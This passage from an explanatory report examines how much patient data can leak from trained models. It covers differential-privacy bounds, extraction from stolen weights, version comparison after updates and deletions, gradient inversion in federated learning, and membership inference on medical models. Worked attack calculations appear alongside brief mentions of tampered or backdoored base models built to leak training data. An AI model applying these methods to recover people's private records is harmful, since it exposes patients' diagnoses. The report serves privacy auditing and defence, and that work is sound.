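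| Epsilon | Validation loss | Sensitivity score of the secret | Best rank band reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.049 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.034 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.058 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 0.43 | Top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 0.48 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 5.45 | First |

The secret ranked first only when epsilon was infinite, meaning there was no formal limit on privacy loss. Those runs used DP-SGD, but with too little noise to guarantee any privacy, so the experiment doesn't break differential privacy.

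At epsilon 10 and 100, the secret scored below the average decoy. The significance of a top-100 rank depends on the number of candidates, which Al Mamun and colleagues do not state. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of the candidates would have outscored the secret at epsilon 10, so it could reach the top 100 only if there were no more than about 130 candidates. In a list that short, a randomly chosen candidate would usually rank in the top 100 too. But such a short list is hard to reconcile with the unpoisoned runs, in which the secret never reached the top 100. The paper gives no scores for those runs.

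The formal limit is also less useful when the list of candidates is short. At epsilon 10, e^ε is about 22,000. If the secret could be any of a billion numbers and appears in only one record, the attacker's chance of guessing it rises from one in a billion to at most about 22,000 in a billion, or 0.002%, plus *δ*. But if the attacker has already narrowed the list to 130 candidates, the same multiplication gives a figure above 100%, so the limit guarantees no protection. At epsilon 100, the multiplier has 44 digits, so the limit is useless even with a billion candidates.

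Differential privacy's guarantee covers anything an attacker can calculate from a model's weights, including its losses. Al Mamun and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that it limits a record's influence on the weights but not the shape of the loss around that record. With a small enough epsilon, no method of ranking candidates can bypass the guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't hide facts that many records share. It also normally protects one record rather than one person, so for a patient with ten scans in the pool, the effective epsilon is ten times as large. Engineers often accept a high epsilon, which sets only a loose limit on leakage, because they assume real attackers will learn far less than the limit allows. But Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can bring actual leakage close to the limit, and they consider an epsilon above 8 unsafe when the model's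 provider is untrusted.

A strict limit can reduce a model's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model with epsilon between 4 and 100, they almost entirely stopped the extraction of training questions, but the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 14% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Al Mamun and colleagues' model also predicted text far worse at epsilon 10 than with almost no noise. Larger datasets usually reduce this loss, so a model trained on a million scans might lose less accuracy than Zhang and colleagues' model did with 5,000 maths problems. But a vendor under pressure to keep its model accurate could reduce the noise until the guarantee disappears and still describe the training as DP-SGD. The hospitals should ask for the value of epsilon and whether it applies to each scan or to each patient.

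## What do stolen weights and successive model updates reveal about people?

A thief who has copied a model's weights can search them for personal records. How much they find depends on the kind of model and whether they have a second version to compare.

### What the weights add to query access

The table compares what an attacker can do with a clinician's login to the hospital model and with its weights.

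| | With a login | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Subject to the vendor's limits and logs | Unlimited and unlogged |
| Output | The final answer, after any filter | Every number the model computes |
| Loss on a chosen record | Usually hidden or rounded | Exact |
| Gradients | None | Exact |
| Further training | None | As much as the thief can afford |

A gradient shows which small changes to the weights would most quickly reduce the model's loss on a record. The same calculation can show which pixels of an input to change, so a thief can improve a guessed image step by step instead of trying images at random.

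A thief who has the weights can also train the model further to test whether a text was in its training data. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained copies of language models to reproduce candidate texts, expecting texts from the original training data to be easier to reproduce. Their method detected training data 10.7% better on average than the next-best method. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) considers a similar attacker who fine-tunes a model on its own answers to bring back private facts that later training has made hard to recover.

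With exact losses, the thief doesn't have to prompt the model repeatedly. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a passage word for word, a user would need about 1,000 attempts on average to see it happen. A thief can calculate that chance in one pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. For a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 90%, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

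### Books and e-mail addresses

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on passages from 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing each of the passages that together made up 43% of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.12%.

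These results concern copyrighted text, but they also show why privacy audits should not rely on averages alone. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained both novels. A low average like this is weak evidence about any one book, and an average over patients would be equally weak evidence about any one patient.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully prevent the extraction of training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers queried four commercial models and recovered thousands of words of the same Harry Potter novel from each, almost word for word. The longest continuous passage was 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 from GPT-4.1.

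There is less evidence on personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that gave GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, an empty e-mail header 5,000 times. The model's replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from its training data, which included e-mails from the energy company Enron. The attack used only ordinary prompts, so it would also work without the weights. The researchers checked every address against the training data, because language models readily invent plausible ones. A thief without that data would have no easy way to separate the real addresses from the invented ones.

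A patient's record may appear only once in a training set, while a famous novel probably appears many times, in whole or in quotation. Appearing only once gives the record partial protection against extraction. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports extracting some Enron addresses from GPT-2-XL, an older language model, after fine-tuning it on text in which each address appeared exactly once.

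The pneumonia detector produces no text, so none of these extraction methods works on it directly. A thief can learn more from its weights by comparing them with those of another version.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose a company trains a model, adds one person's records to the training data and trains it again. Apart from randomness in training, the two versions differ only because of those records, so comparing them may reveal what the records contained.

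A thief can often get two versions of a model from one break-in. The hospitals' vendor keeps earlier weights alongside the current ones, and the base model is public. But each monthly update to the hospital model reflects thousands of new scans, which makes it much harder to isolate one patient.

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of leak on small models. The attacks in *Updates-Leak* (2019) needed only query access. The researchers sent a model the same inputs before and after an update, then trained a second model to turn the changes in its answers into reconstructions of the added data. The default setup used 10,000 substitute models, which took a lot of computing.

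In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Reddit comments, then retrained it on those comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. To find the new material, they scored phrases by adding up how much the probability of each word had risen between the two versions. In a search for phrases starting with "Turkey", "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. When they searched the updated model alone, it didn't rank in the top 10,000.

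Mixing more public text into the same update did little to hide phrases the researchers planted. Further training on other public text helped much more, cutting one phrase's score from 3.27 to 0.26 out of 5. A company that skips some releases may therefore leak less than one that publishes every version.

Later methods compare a public base model with its fine-tuned version, but they mostly reveal the type of data rather than individual records. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes how to select public documents that resemble the fine-tuning data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the data came from each source, with an average error of about 5 percentage points in its best results. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in the two models' predictions to work out what the model learned from fine-tuning. A thief who applied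 these methods to the hospital model might learn that the vendor had used data from a specialist clinic, without learning who attended it.

### How deletion can expose the deleted record

Comparing two versions of a model works best when they differ by a single record, as they can after a deletion request. A patient who asks a company to delete their record may therefore make it easier to recover.

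The mathematics is simplest for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a patient's stay from the number of earlier admissions. Four patients with 0, 1, 2 and 3 earlier admissions stayed for 1, 2, 3 and 14 days. The best-fitting line is

days = 4 × admissions − 1.

The fourth patient asks for deletion, and the hospital refits the line to the other three:

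days = 1 × admissions + 1.

An attacker with both formulas can see that the deleted record had raised the slope by 3 and changed the constant by −2. These changes also depend on the other patients, so the attacker needs three totals for the original group: the sum of the squared admissions (0 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 14), the sum of the admissions (6) and the number of patients (4). The calculation is then

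14 × 3 + 6 × (−2) = 30

6 × 3 + 4 × (−2) = 10

30 ÷ 10 = 3.

The deleted patient had three earlier admissions. The new formula predicts a stay of 4 days for this patient, and the real stay was 10 days longer, so the attacker now has the whole record: three earlier admissions and a stay of 14 days.

If the hospital used more facts about each patient, the same method would recover every fact. A real attacker wouldn't know the exact totals but could estimate them from public data about similar people. The public dataset can be a different size, because its size cancels out in the final division. Only the last step, which recovers the length of stay, also requires the number of patients.

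In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) used this method to recover deleted records almost perfectly from models that predicted income using US census data. Membership inference on such models had done little better than guessing, so they would have seemed safe in an audit of a single version. The researchers had fully retrained each model without the deleted record, so flawed unlearning didn't cause the leak.

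The method also works when engineers train only the last layer of a public base model. The attacker first recovers the base model's internal description of the deleted image, then searches for an image that matches it. If the hospitals' vendor had adapted its base model this way, a single deletion would be riskier than if the vendor had retrained every layer.

Deep networks in which every layer is trained are harder to attack. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the difference between the weights before and after an image was unlearned to estimate that image's gradient, then searched for an image with a similar gradient. The attack recovered recognisable pictures when the owner had used approximate unlearning, which quickly adjusts the existing weights. After full retraining, it mostly failed unless the training set had only 4 to 16 images. Retraining introduces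 random differences that obscure the effect of one record.

Hu and colleagues could infer only the deleted images' label, such as "airplane", when they had query access alone. After full retraining, they identified the right label for nine of ten classes when the owner had deleted every image in the class, but for only three when the owner had deleted about five images out of 50. This method probably couldn't detect the deletion of one scan from the hospital model's million.

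In the researchers' tests, fine-tuning the unlearned model on 100 extra images blurred the recovered pictures enough to meet their threshold for safety, and average accuracy went up. This is more encouraging than their conclusion that defences greatly reduce a model's usefulness, but they didn't test an attacker who knew about the extra training.

### Deleted text in language models

Full retraining protects language models less well. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after retraining without certain texts. Their attack favours words to which the old model assigns a higher probability than the new one does. In one version, the attacker squares the old model's probability for a word and divides the result by the new model's.

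For example, suppose that when completing a patient's diagnosis, the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 40% and "lupus" 30%, while the retrained model gives them 40% and 10%. The old model alone would output "asthma". The attack scores "asthma" at 0.4² ÷ 0.4 = 0.4 and "lupus" at 0.3² ÷ 0.1 = 0.9, so it chooses "lupus", the word whose probability fell when the record was deleted.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 invented patient notes, assuming the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. With only the retrained model, the attack recovered none of the deleted notes exactly. It recovered 14% with only the old model and 21% with both. On news articles, comparing the old and retrained versions raised the rate from 10.1% to 22.4% for one model and from 38.4% to 43.8% for another.

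An attacker could therefore recover most of the exposed patient notes from the old model alone. Retraining the model doesn't change a copy that has already been stolen. The attacker may not need stolen weights if the service provides word probabilities, since those saved from earlier queries would be enough.

Organisations often process deletion requests in batches. Batching makes the attack on images harder, although Hu and colleagues still recovered a few recognisable pictures after 128 were deleted together. It seems to help less with text, where Wu and colleagues found that the number of deleted passages had little effect.

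Differential privacy also limits what a comparison between versions can reveal, but each release weakens the protection. If a vendor published 12 monthly versions, each with an epsilon of 2, a scan used to train all of them would have a combined epsilon of up to 24 by simple addition. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced leakage but made their models less useful. They thought restricting access and returning only a few of the model's predictions was more promising, but this stops working once someone steals the weights.

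### Effects on people who asked for nothing

Adding or removing one person's data can also change how much a model reveals about others. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of e-mail addresses in their training data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Some of the newly extractable addresses had been in the data before the doubling. In the most extreme case, adding other people's addresses made an existing group's addresses more than seven times as easy to extract.

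Removing data had a similar side effect. The researchers deleted every address they had managed to extract, retrained the model and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The model then produced new addresses, belonging to people whose data had seemed safe. The prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds of deletion. The team also retrained models without deleting anything, and found that chance differences between training runs didn't explain the result.

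Some addresses became extractable only after the model trained on later text, often because that text contained similar names. When the researchers removed the overlapping text, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. A company that updates a language model therefore can't rely on a privacy check of an earlier version, even for records that haven't changed.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a related effect in membership inference. After a model's owner made it unlearn some people's data, attackers could more easily identify the people whose data remained. Comparing the model before and after unlearning improved the attack by up to 12%.

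### Turning federated updates back into images

During normal federated learning, the central server has both the model it sent out and the changes each hospital returned. It can therefore compare the model before and after each hospital's training, using information that a thief would have to steal.

To recover a scan, a curious server can use gradient inversion. It starts with a random image and calculates the update that the image would have produced. It then adjusts the pixels to make this update more like the real one, and repeats the process thousands of times. A common measure of the mismatch is

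1 − (*g* · *g**) ÷ (‖*g*‖ ‖*g**‖),

where *g* is the update from the guessed image and *g** is the hospital's update. The result is 0 when both point in the same direction. Attackers usually add a penalty for unnatural-looking noise.

The attack is easiest when the update comes from one image and one training step. Hospitals normally train on batches of images and average their gradients. If two scans would change a weight by 0.2 and 0.8, the server receives only the average, 0.5, which could also come from 0.4 and 0.6. The averages for millions of weights still contain a lot of information, but the server has to reconstruct all the images in the batch together.

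Local training steps obscure the scans further. The server knows the weights before the first step and after the last, but not the ones in between, so it has to reconstruct those too. A hospital that trains once through 50,000 scans in batches of 32 takes about 1,560 steps before it sends an update. Some researchers have still recovered data after several local passes, so extra steps don't guarantee privacy.

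*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that larger batches, more complex networks and better-trained models all make reconstructions less accurate. Doubling image resolution weakened the attack more than doubling the batch size did, so full-size X-rays should be safer than thumbnails.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested modern image models under conditions closer to real use in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They concluded that reconstruction was improbable even with one image per batch. This result is reassuring for a large, modern pneumonia detector, but it assumes that the server follows the training protocol and has no model of what the images usually look like. A server with public chest X-rays could build such a model, and chest X-rays look much more alike than everyday photographs.

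*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes an attack that gets that kind of help from an image generator trained on pictures similar to the victim's, and shows reconstructions from batches of 4 and 16 images after a single training step. A dishonest server could also tamper with the starting model so that it leaks, as *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes for language models. Secure aggregation would hide each hospital's update from the server and reveal only the sum.

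Concern about gradient inversion has already affected a health project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that the other participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risks.

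The pilot used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results for images don't show that the authority was too cautious. Bertran and colleagues recovered records from tabular data almost perfectly, but the model versions they compared differed by only one training record, and a hospital's update would normally combine many.

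## How exposed are patients whose records trained a medical model?

Most of the leaks described so far involved photographs, books or e-mails, but researchers have also attacked models trained on real patient records. Many of these attacks do little better than guessing when averaged over everyone in the training data, yet a few patients are almost completely exposed.

The best evidence comes from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), in which Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested membership inference attacks on seven sets of clinical data. The attacker only wants to know whether a patient's record was in the training data and, unlike someone who plants medical misinformation, changes nothing. The study covered diagnostic models, which return a prediction rather than text, as the hospital model does.

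| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Type and stage of eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Malignant, benign or no growth |
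| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A model is often slightly more confident about records it has trained on. High confidence alone doesn't show that a record was in the training data, because a model is also confident about easy cases it has never seen. The likelihood-ratio attack accounts for this by estimating how confident a model would be about a particular record with and without having trained on it.

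Suppose an attacker has a chest X-ray of a patient called Maria and knows that she had pneumonia. The attacker trains reference models on similar X-rays and includes Maria's scan in the training data for half of them. Each reference model gives a probability *p* that her scan shows pneumonia. These probabilities bunch near 100%, so the attacker converts each one to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which spreads them into roughly a bell curve. Say the converted values average 4.2 (a probability of 98.5%) for models trained on Maria's scan and 2 (88%) for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups.

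The attacker now needs to query the hospital model only once, with Maria's scan. The model gives a probability of 98%, or 3.9 after conversion. Based on the two bell curves, this answer is about 1,000 times as likely if her scan was in the training data as if it wasn't, a number called the likelihood ratio. If the attacker treats any answer above 97.2% as a sign of membership, the test will catch about 90% of models trained on her scan and wrongly flag about 0.1% of models that weren't.

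To measure how exposed each patient was, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. Any given patient's records were therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100. The researchers scored each record with

AUC = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) ÷ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²)),

where *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the average and standard deviation of the converted confidence in models trained on the record, *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the same figures for the other models, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Maria's score would be Φ(2.2 ÷ 0.71), or 0.999. If her two averages had differed by only 0.05, it would have been 0.53.

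In every dataset, a small group of patients had scores close to 1, while the score for the dataset as a whole stayed close to 0.5. Averaging easily hides such a group, since an attack that identified one patient in 1,000 perfectly and guessed for everyone else would have an average score of 0.5005. Knolle and colleagues therefore want privacy audits to report results for each patient. A regulator or hospital could require this before a model is released.

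The researchers trained the models with reasonable care. They took steps to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training records too closely, and the models' diagnostic accuracy was within a few percentage points of published results. But the patient-level scores assume an attacker with the resources to estimate both bell curves accurately. They also reflect each patient's most exposed record, on the grounds that identifying one record is enough to identify the patient. An attacker who has a different scan of the patient may do worse.

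### What the attacker must already have

In the Technical University of Munich's announcement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, says an attacker needs access to the model, the record in question, and computers running models based on the same type of data. The attack also uses the record's correct diagnosis, which the attacker would have to know or guess.

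Membership inference therefore can't give a stranger a copy of Maria's X-ray. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that someone who wants medical records will often find it simpler to steal them from a hospital's systems. A stolen record can also give an attacker what they need to begin a membership test.

Computing power is less of an obstacle to attackers than it used to be. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model, without training a model themselves or needing a specialised processor. The attack scored 0.61 on one model and 0.65 on the other. The records inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals, so the attack may have relied partly on differences between the hospitals' images. A real attacker would probably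 benefit from such differences too.

The attacker does not always need the whole record. The attack was weaker overall but still worked very well on some patients when the attacker had only the age, sex, main complaints and vital signs from an emergency visit, or only one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram. A later record may also reveal whether a patient's earlier records were used in training. In a follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that a model's predictions on some patients' new records changed depending on whether it had trained on their old ones.

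Federated learning doesn't protect against this attack because the attack needs only the finished model. Differential privacy does help, and stricter limits reduced the risk to patients in Knolle and colleagues' tests. At an epsilon of 1, though, some patients' scores still exceeded the guarantee's implied maximum, because the researchers had set the limit per record and these patients had contributed several records.

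### From a hit to a diagnosis

A positive result doesn't mean that the patient was certainly in the training data. That depends on how likely membership was to begin with, which Bayes' rule takes into account:

probability of membership after a hit = (prior × hit rate) ÷ (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate).

The prior is the probability, before the attack, that a person was in the training data. If 1,000 out of 100,000 people were in it, the prior is 1%. An attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag 99 of the other 99,000. If it catches 90% of the real members, it produces 900 correct hits and 99 false ones, so each hit has about a 90% chance of being correct. If it catches only 1% of them, it produces 10 correct hits and the same 99 false ones, and that chance falls to about 9%.

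| Hit rate | Certainty with a 1% prior | Certainty with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 22% | 69% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |

The middle row corresponds to an AUC of 0.95 if the two bell curves have the same spread. Knolle and colleagues call an attack with that score or higher near-perfect, but an attacker who can tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 would still miss most members. Catching 90% of them at that false-alarm rate, as in Maria's case, takes an AUC of about 0.999. A weak attack can still be convincing when the attacker already has good reason to suspect membership. Someone who knows that Maria lives near one of the 20 hospitals and has had a chest X-ray there starts with a prior much higher than 1%.

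Even an attacker who is certain that a patient's record was in the training data may learn little from it. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, quotes Ben Glocker, another author of the *Nature* paper, as saying that membership may reveal almost nothing if the model was trained on a broad population, but can directly reveal sensitive information if it was trained on patients with a particular disease. The researchers' example is a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An ordinary blood test doesn't show that someone has cancer, but everyone in the model's training data had it, so an attacker who has a patient's blood test and confirms membership learns the diagnosis.

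Knowing that a patient's record was in the training data reveals a diagnosis when nearly everyone in the data had the condition and the attacker's copy of the record doesn't already show it. If half of the training patients had been healthy volunteers, an attacker who was 90% certain that a patient was in the data could infer only about a 45% chance of cancer, plus a little because the patient might have cancer even if they weren't in the data. Including people who tested negative for a disease weakens the inference in the same way.

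### Larger models and rarer patients

Exposure rose sharply with larger models and higher-resolution images. On the skin images, no patient had a score of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share of patients with such a score rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same kind and 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a more powerful design. The share reached 1 in 10 when the researchers gave that transformer images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64.

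The last jump came from more detailed images rather than a bigger network, which is worrying because hospitals normally use far more detailed images than these. However, the skin dataset was the smallest of the seven. The trend was similar on the much larger CheXpert dataset, but attacks there were less successful overall. The researchers also trained every model in this comparison with settings chosen for the smallest one, and better settings might have changed the larger models' results. A detector trained on a million scans could well expose a smaller share of its patients, but this would need to be tested.

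The larger models also diagnosed skin conditions much better, so a hospital that chose the smallest network would lose accuracy. Knolle and colleagues think some conflict between accuracy and privacy is unavoidable, particularly for rare diseases. A model can learn what pneumonia looks like from thousands of patients, but it may have to learn a rare disease from a handful, and it then retains more about each of them.

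The most exposed records fit this explanation. The team took the 1% of records most vulnerable to the attack in each of four datasets and compared them with the full dataset. Among the emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as expected. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected and cancer patients 18% more often. Among the mammograms, images with a finding suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models had learned to predict only breast density and were never given those findings.

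Group size correlated only weakly to moderately with risk, so it explains only part of the pattern. Having an ordinary record still seems to give a patient some protection from this attack. But an attacker who can also add training data may be able to remove that protection, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with mislabelled copies.

### Models that continue a patient's history

Some newer medical models generate records as well as classify them. A health-record foundation model learns from long sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and predicts which codes come next. An attacker who knows part of a patient's history could enter it and see whether the model fills in the rest.

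It is hard to tell whether a model's prediction comes from a memorized patient record or from general medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. The model predicted HIV in more than 30% of attempts, but a doctor might have suspected HIV from the same result. A more troubling example is a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts.

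Six tests of memorisation on EHRMamba2, a model trained on records from a Boston hospital, gave mostly weak or negative results. Given only a patient's age, the model was not much better than chance at predicting sensitive diagnoses. Given the first 50 codes of the record as well, its AUC for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness rose to between 0.72 and 0.75, although better medical reasoning could explain the rise. The generated histories closest to real ones were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results. Membership inference found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data, even with long stretches of their records. An attempt to recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summaries of patients did no better than guessing.

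In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model was recalling patients' records or drawing on general medical knowledge. They trained a model on 228,508 patients and compared its answers about them with its answers about patients it had never seen. Each prompt contained just enough of a patient's history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data. All patients in the main test had been diagnosed with depression, but the prompts omitted this. At its most accurate stage of training, the model mentioned depression in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so training on a patient's record did not make it more likely to mention the diagnosis.

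They then trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Medical knowledge could not predict this label, so any success at recovering it had to come from memorisation. The model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. A model deliberately overfitted to only 1,000 patients scored a perfect 1.000, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation.

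These results are reassuring but limited. The prompts in the depression test were short, and the model's output limit sometimes ended the text before the point in the record where the diagnosis appeared. The model was also small, with about 50 million weights, and Knolle and colleagues' findings suggest that a larger one would retain more.

### Models trained on clinical text

Llemr is a language model that researchers fine-tuned on health records to answer questions about them. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others, and used the model's loss to guess which pairs it had been trained on. The attack scored 0.539, and with a false-positive rate of 1% it identified 1.46% of the training pairs. By Bayes' rule, if an attacker thought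 there was a 1% chance that a pair was in the training data, a hit would raise that to only about 1.5%. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker doesn't need the exact text, but the attack found little leakage either way. These scores are averages, so a few patients could still be highly exposed.

Doctors' notes appear riskier than coded records. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) report the largest leak from a medical language model. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States. They then asked it to write a note about a particular patient, varying how much information they gave it to start from.

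| What the attacker knows | Share of the generated note copied from the patient's real notes | Average AUC for six sensitive diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| Name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice | Much higher | 0.74 |

The second row contains no medical information, and a relative, a billing clerk or anyone who finds an appointment reminder might know everything in it. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage of 30 tokens or more, and the copied text in them came from an average of nearly three notes about the patient. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but only 0.58 for depression.

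Ronaghi and colleagues also ran the test on similar patients outside the training data. The average AUC was 0.22 higher for the training patients, so the model was using information it had retained about individuals, beyond what it could infer from their names or ages. When the attacker had only public facts, the AUC did not differ between the groups.

Several features of the experiment probably make the danger look greater than it would be in practice. The notes still contained patients' names, which hospitals often remove before training. The researchers chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and tested the model before the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They calculated the AUC only from generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of them for abortion. 36% of the copied tokens were part of standard phrases, such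 as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have.

Model size and repeated text can explain the large gap between this result and Stibbe and colleagues'. Qwen3.5-9B has about 180 times as many weights as their model. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so the training data may repeat the same sentence about a patient many times, next to the patient's name. Removing names and repeated text is the obvious first step.

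Removing names doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attacker already has the record. *De-identification is not enough* describes an attack on a model that assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The model was trained on 8,066 de-identified notes, and the attack still achieved an AUC of 0.79. Shortening the notes reduced the leak slightly but also made the model less accurate.

### Harm without an outside attacker

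Memorisation can affect patients even if nobody attacks the model. In their follow-up study, Knolle and colleagues took patients who returned for care and compared predictions from models that had trained on their earlier records with predictions from models that hadn't. When patients came back with a new condition, models that had trained on their earlier healthy records were more likely to miss it. The effect was small on average, but for some records it changed a predicted probability by more than 70 percentage points. The researchers could still detect it in some electrocardiograms taken over 25 years later.

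This problem would arise constantly with the hospital model, because its patients return to the same 20 hospitals that supplied its training data. The vendor couldn't easily exclude returning patients whose scans were used in training. If the hospitals had removed names from the scans to protect privacy, it would be hard to tell who those patients were.

Staff can also expose records by putting them into AI tools. Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, disclosed one such case on 5 November 2026, two months after discovering it. Unnamed individuals had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools for machine-learning research without the patients' permission, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026). The information included medical record numbers, dates and times of service, facility and provider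 names, diagnoses, treatment plans and past procedures. It did not include patients' names, addresses, Social Security numbers or financial details.

Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had obtained it. The records are harder to trace to a person without names, but anyone with access to the hospital's systems could look up a medical record number. Deletion would solve only part of the problem if a company had already trained a model on the records. Stempniak does not report that any company had done so.

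A similar mistake occurred at Loma Linda University Health in California in May 2026. During an approved study, someone uploaded a file with record numbers, dates of birth and some orthopaedic information to an outside AI platform, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* (2026). Loma Linda also asked for the data to be deleted.

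The dispute over Foresight, a model that predicts future health events from past ones, was about permission to use patient records rather than a leak. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers trained it on more than 10 billion events from the National Health Service records of about 57 million people in England, after removing identifying details. NHS England paused the project in 2025 after a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee said nobody had told it that the training data included family doctors' records collected for COVID-19 research. NHS England's page on the project, last edited in July 2025, lists it as "currently paused".

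Unlike the cancer model, Foresight was trained on data from almost everyone in England, so knowing that someone's records were included reveals next to nothing about them. An attacker would learn more by giving the model part of a person's medical history and asking for the rest. Outsiders can't do this at present, because the data and the model stay inside a secure NHS system that only approved researchers can use.

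The risk could grow if the Foresight project resumes. Its developers described the data as "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), and they hope to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. The notes might make Foresight more accurate, but Ronaghi and colleagues extracted the most from this kind of data.

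## What did recent break-ins to AI pipelines reach?

At Weill Cornell, researchers put patient records into AI tools themselves, and nobody broke in. In 2026, however, intruders broke into a supplier of training data, a website that hosts models and datasets, and a company that trains and runs models for others. Like the hospitals' vendor, all three hold data or weights for many customers. Public accounts of these break-ins give a fair amount of detail about what the intruders read, but much less about what they could have changed.

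### Mercor

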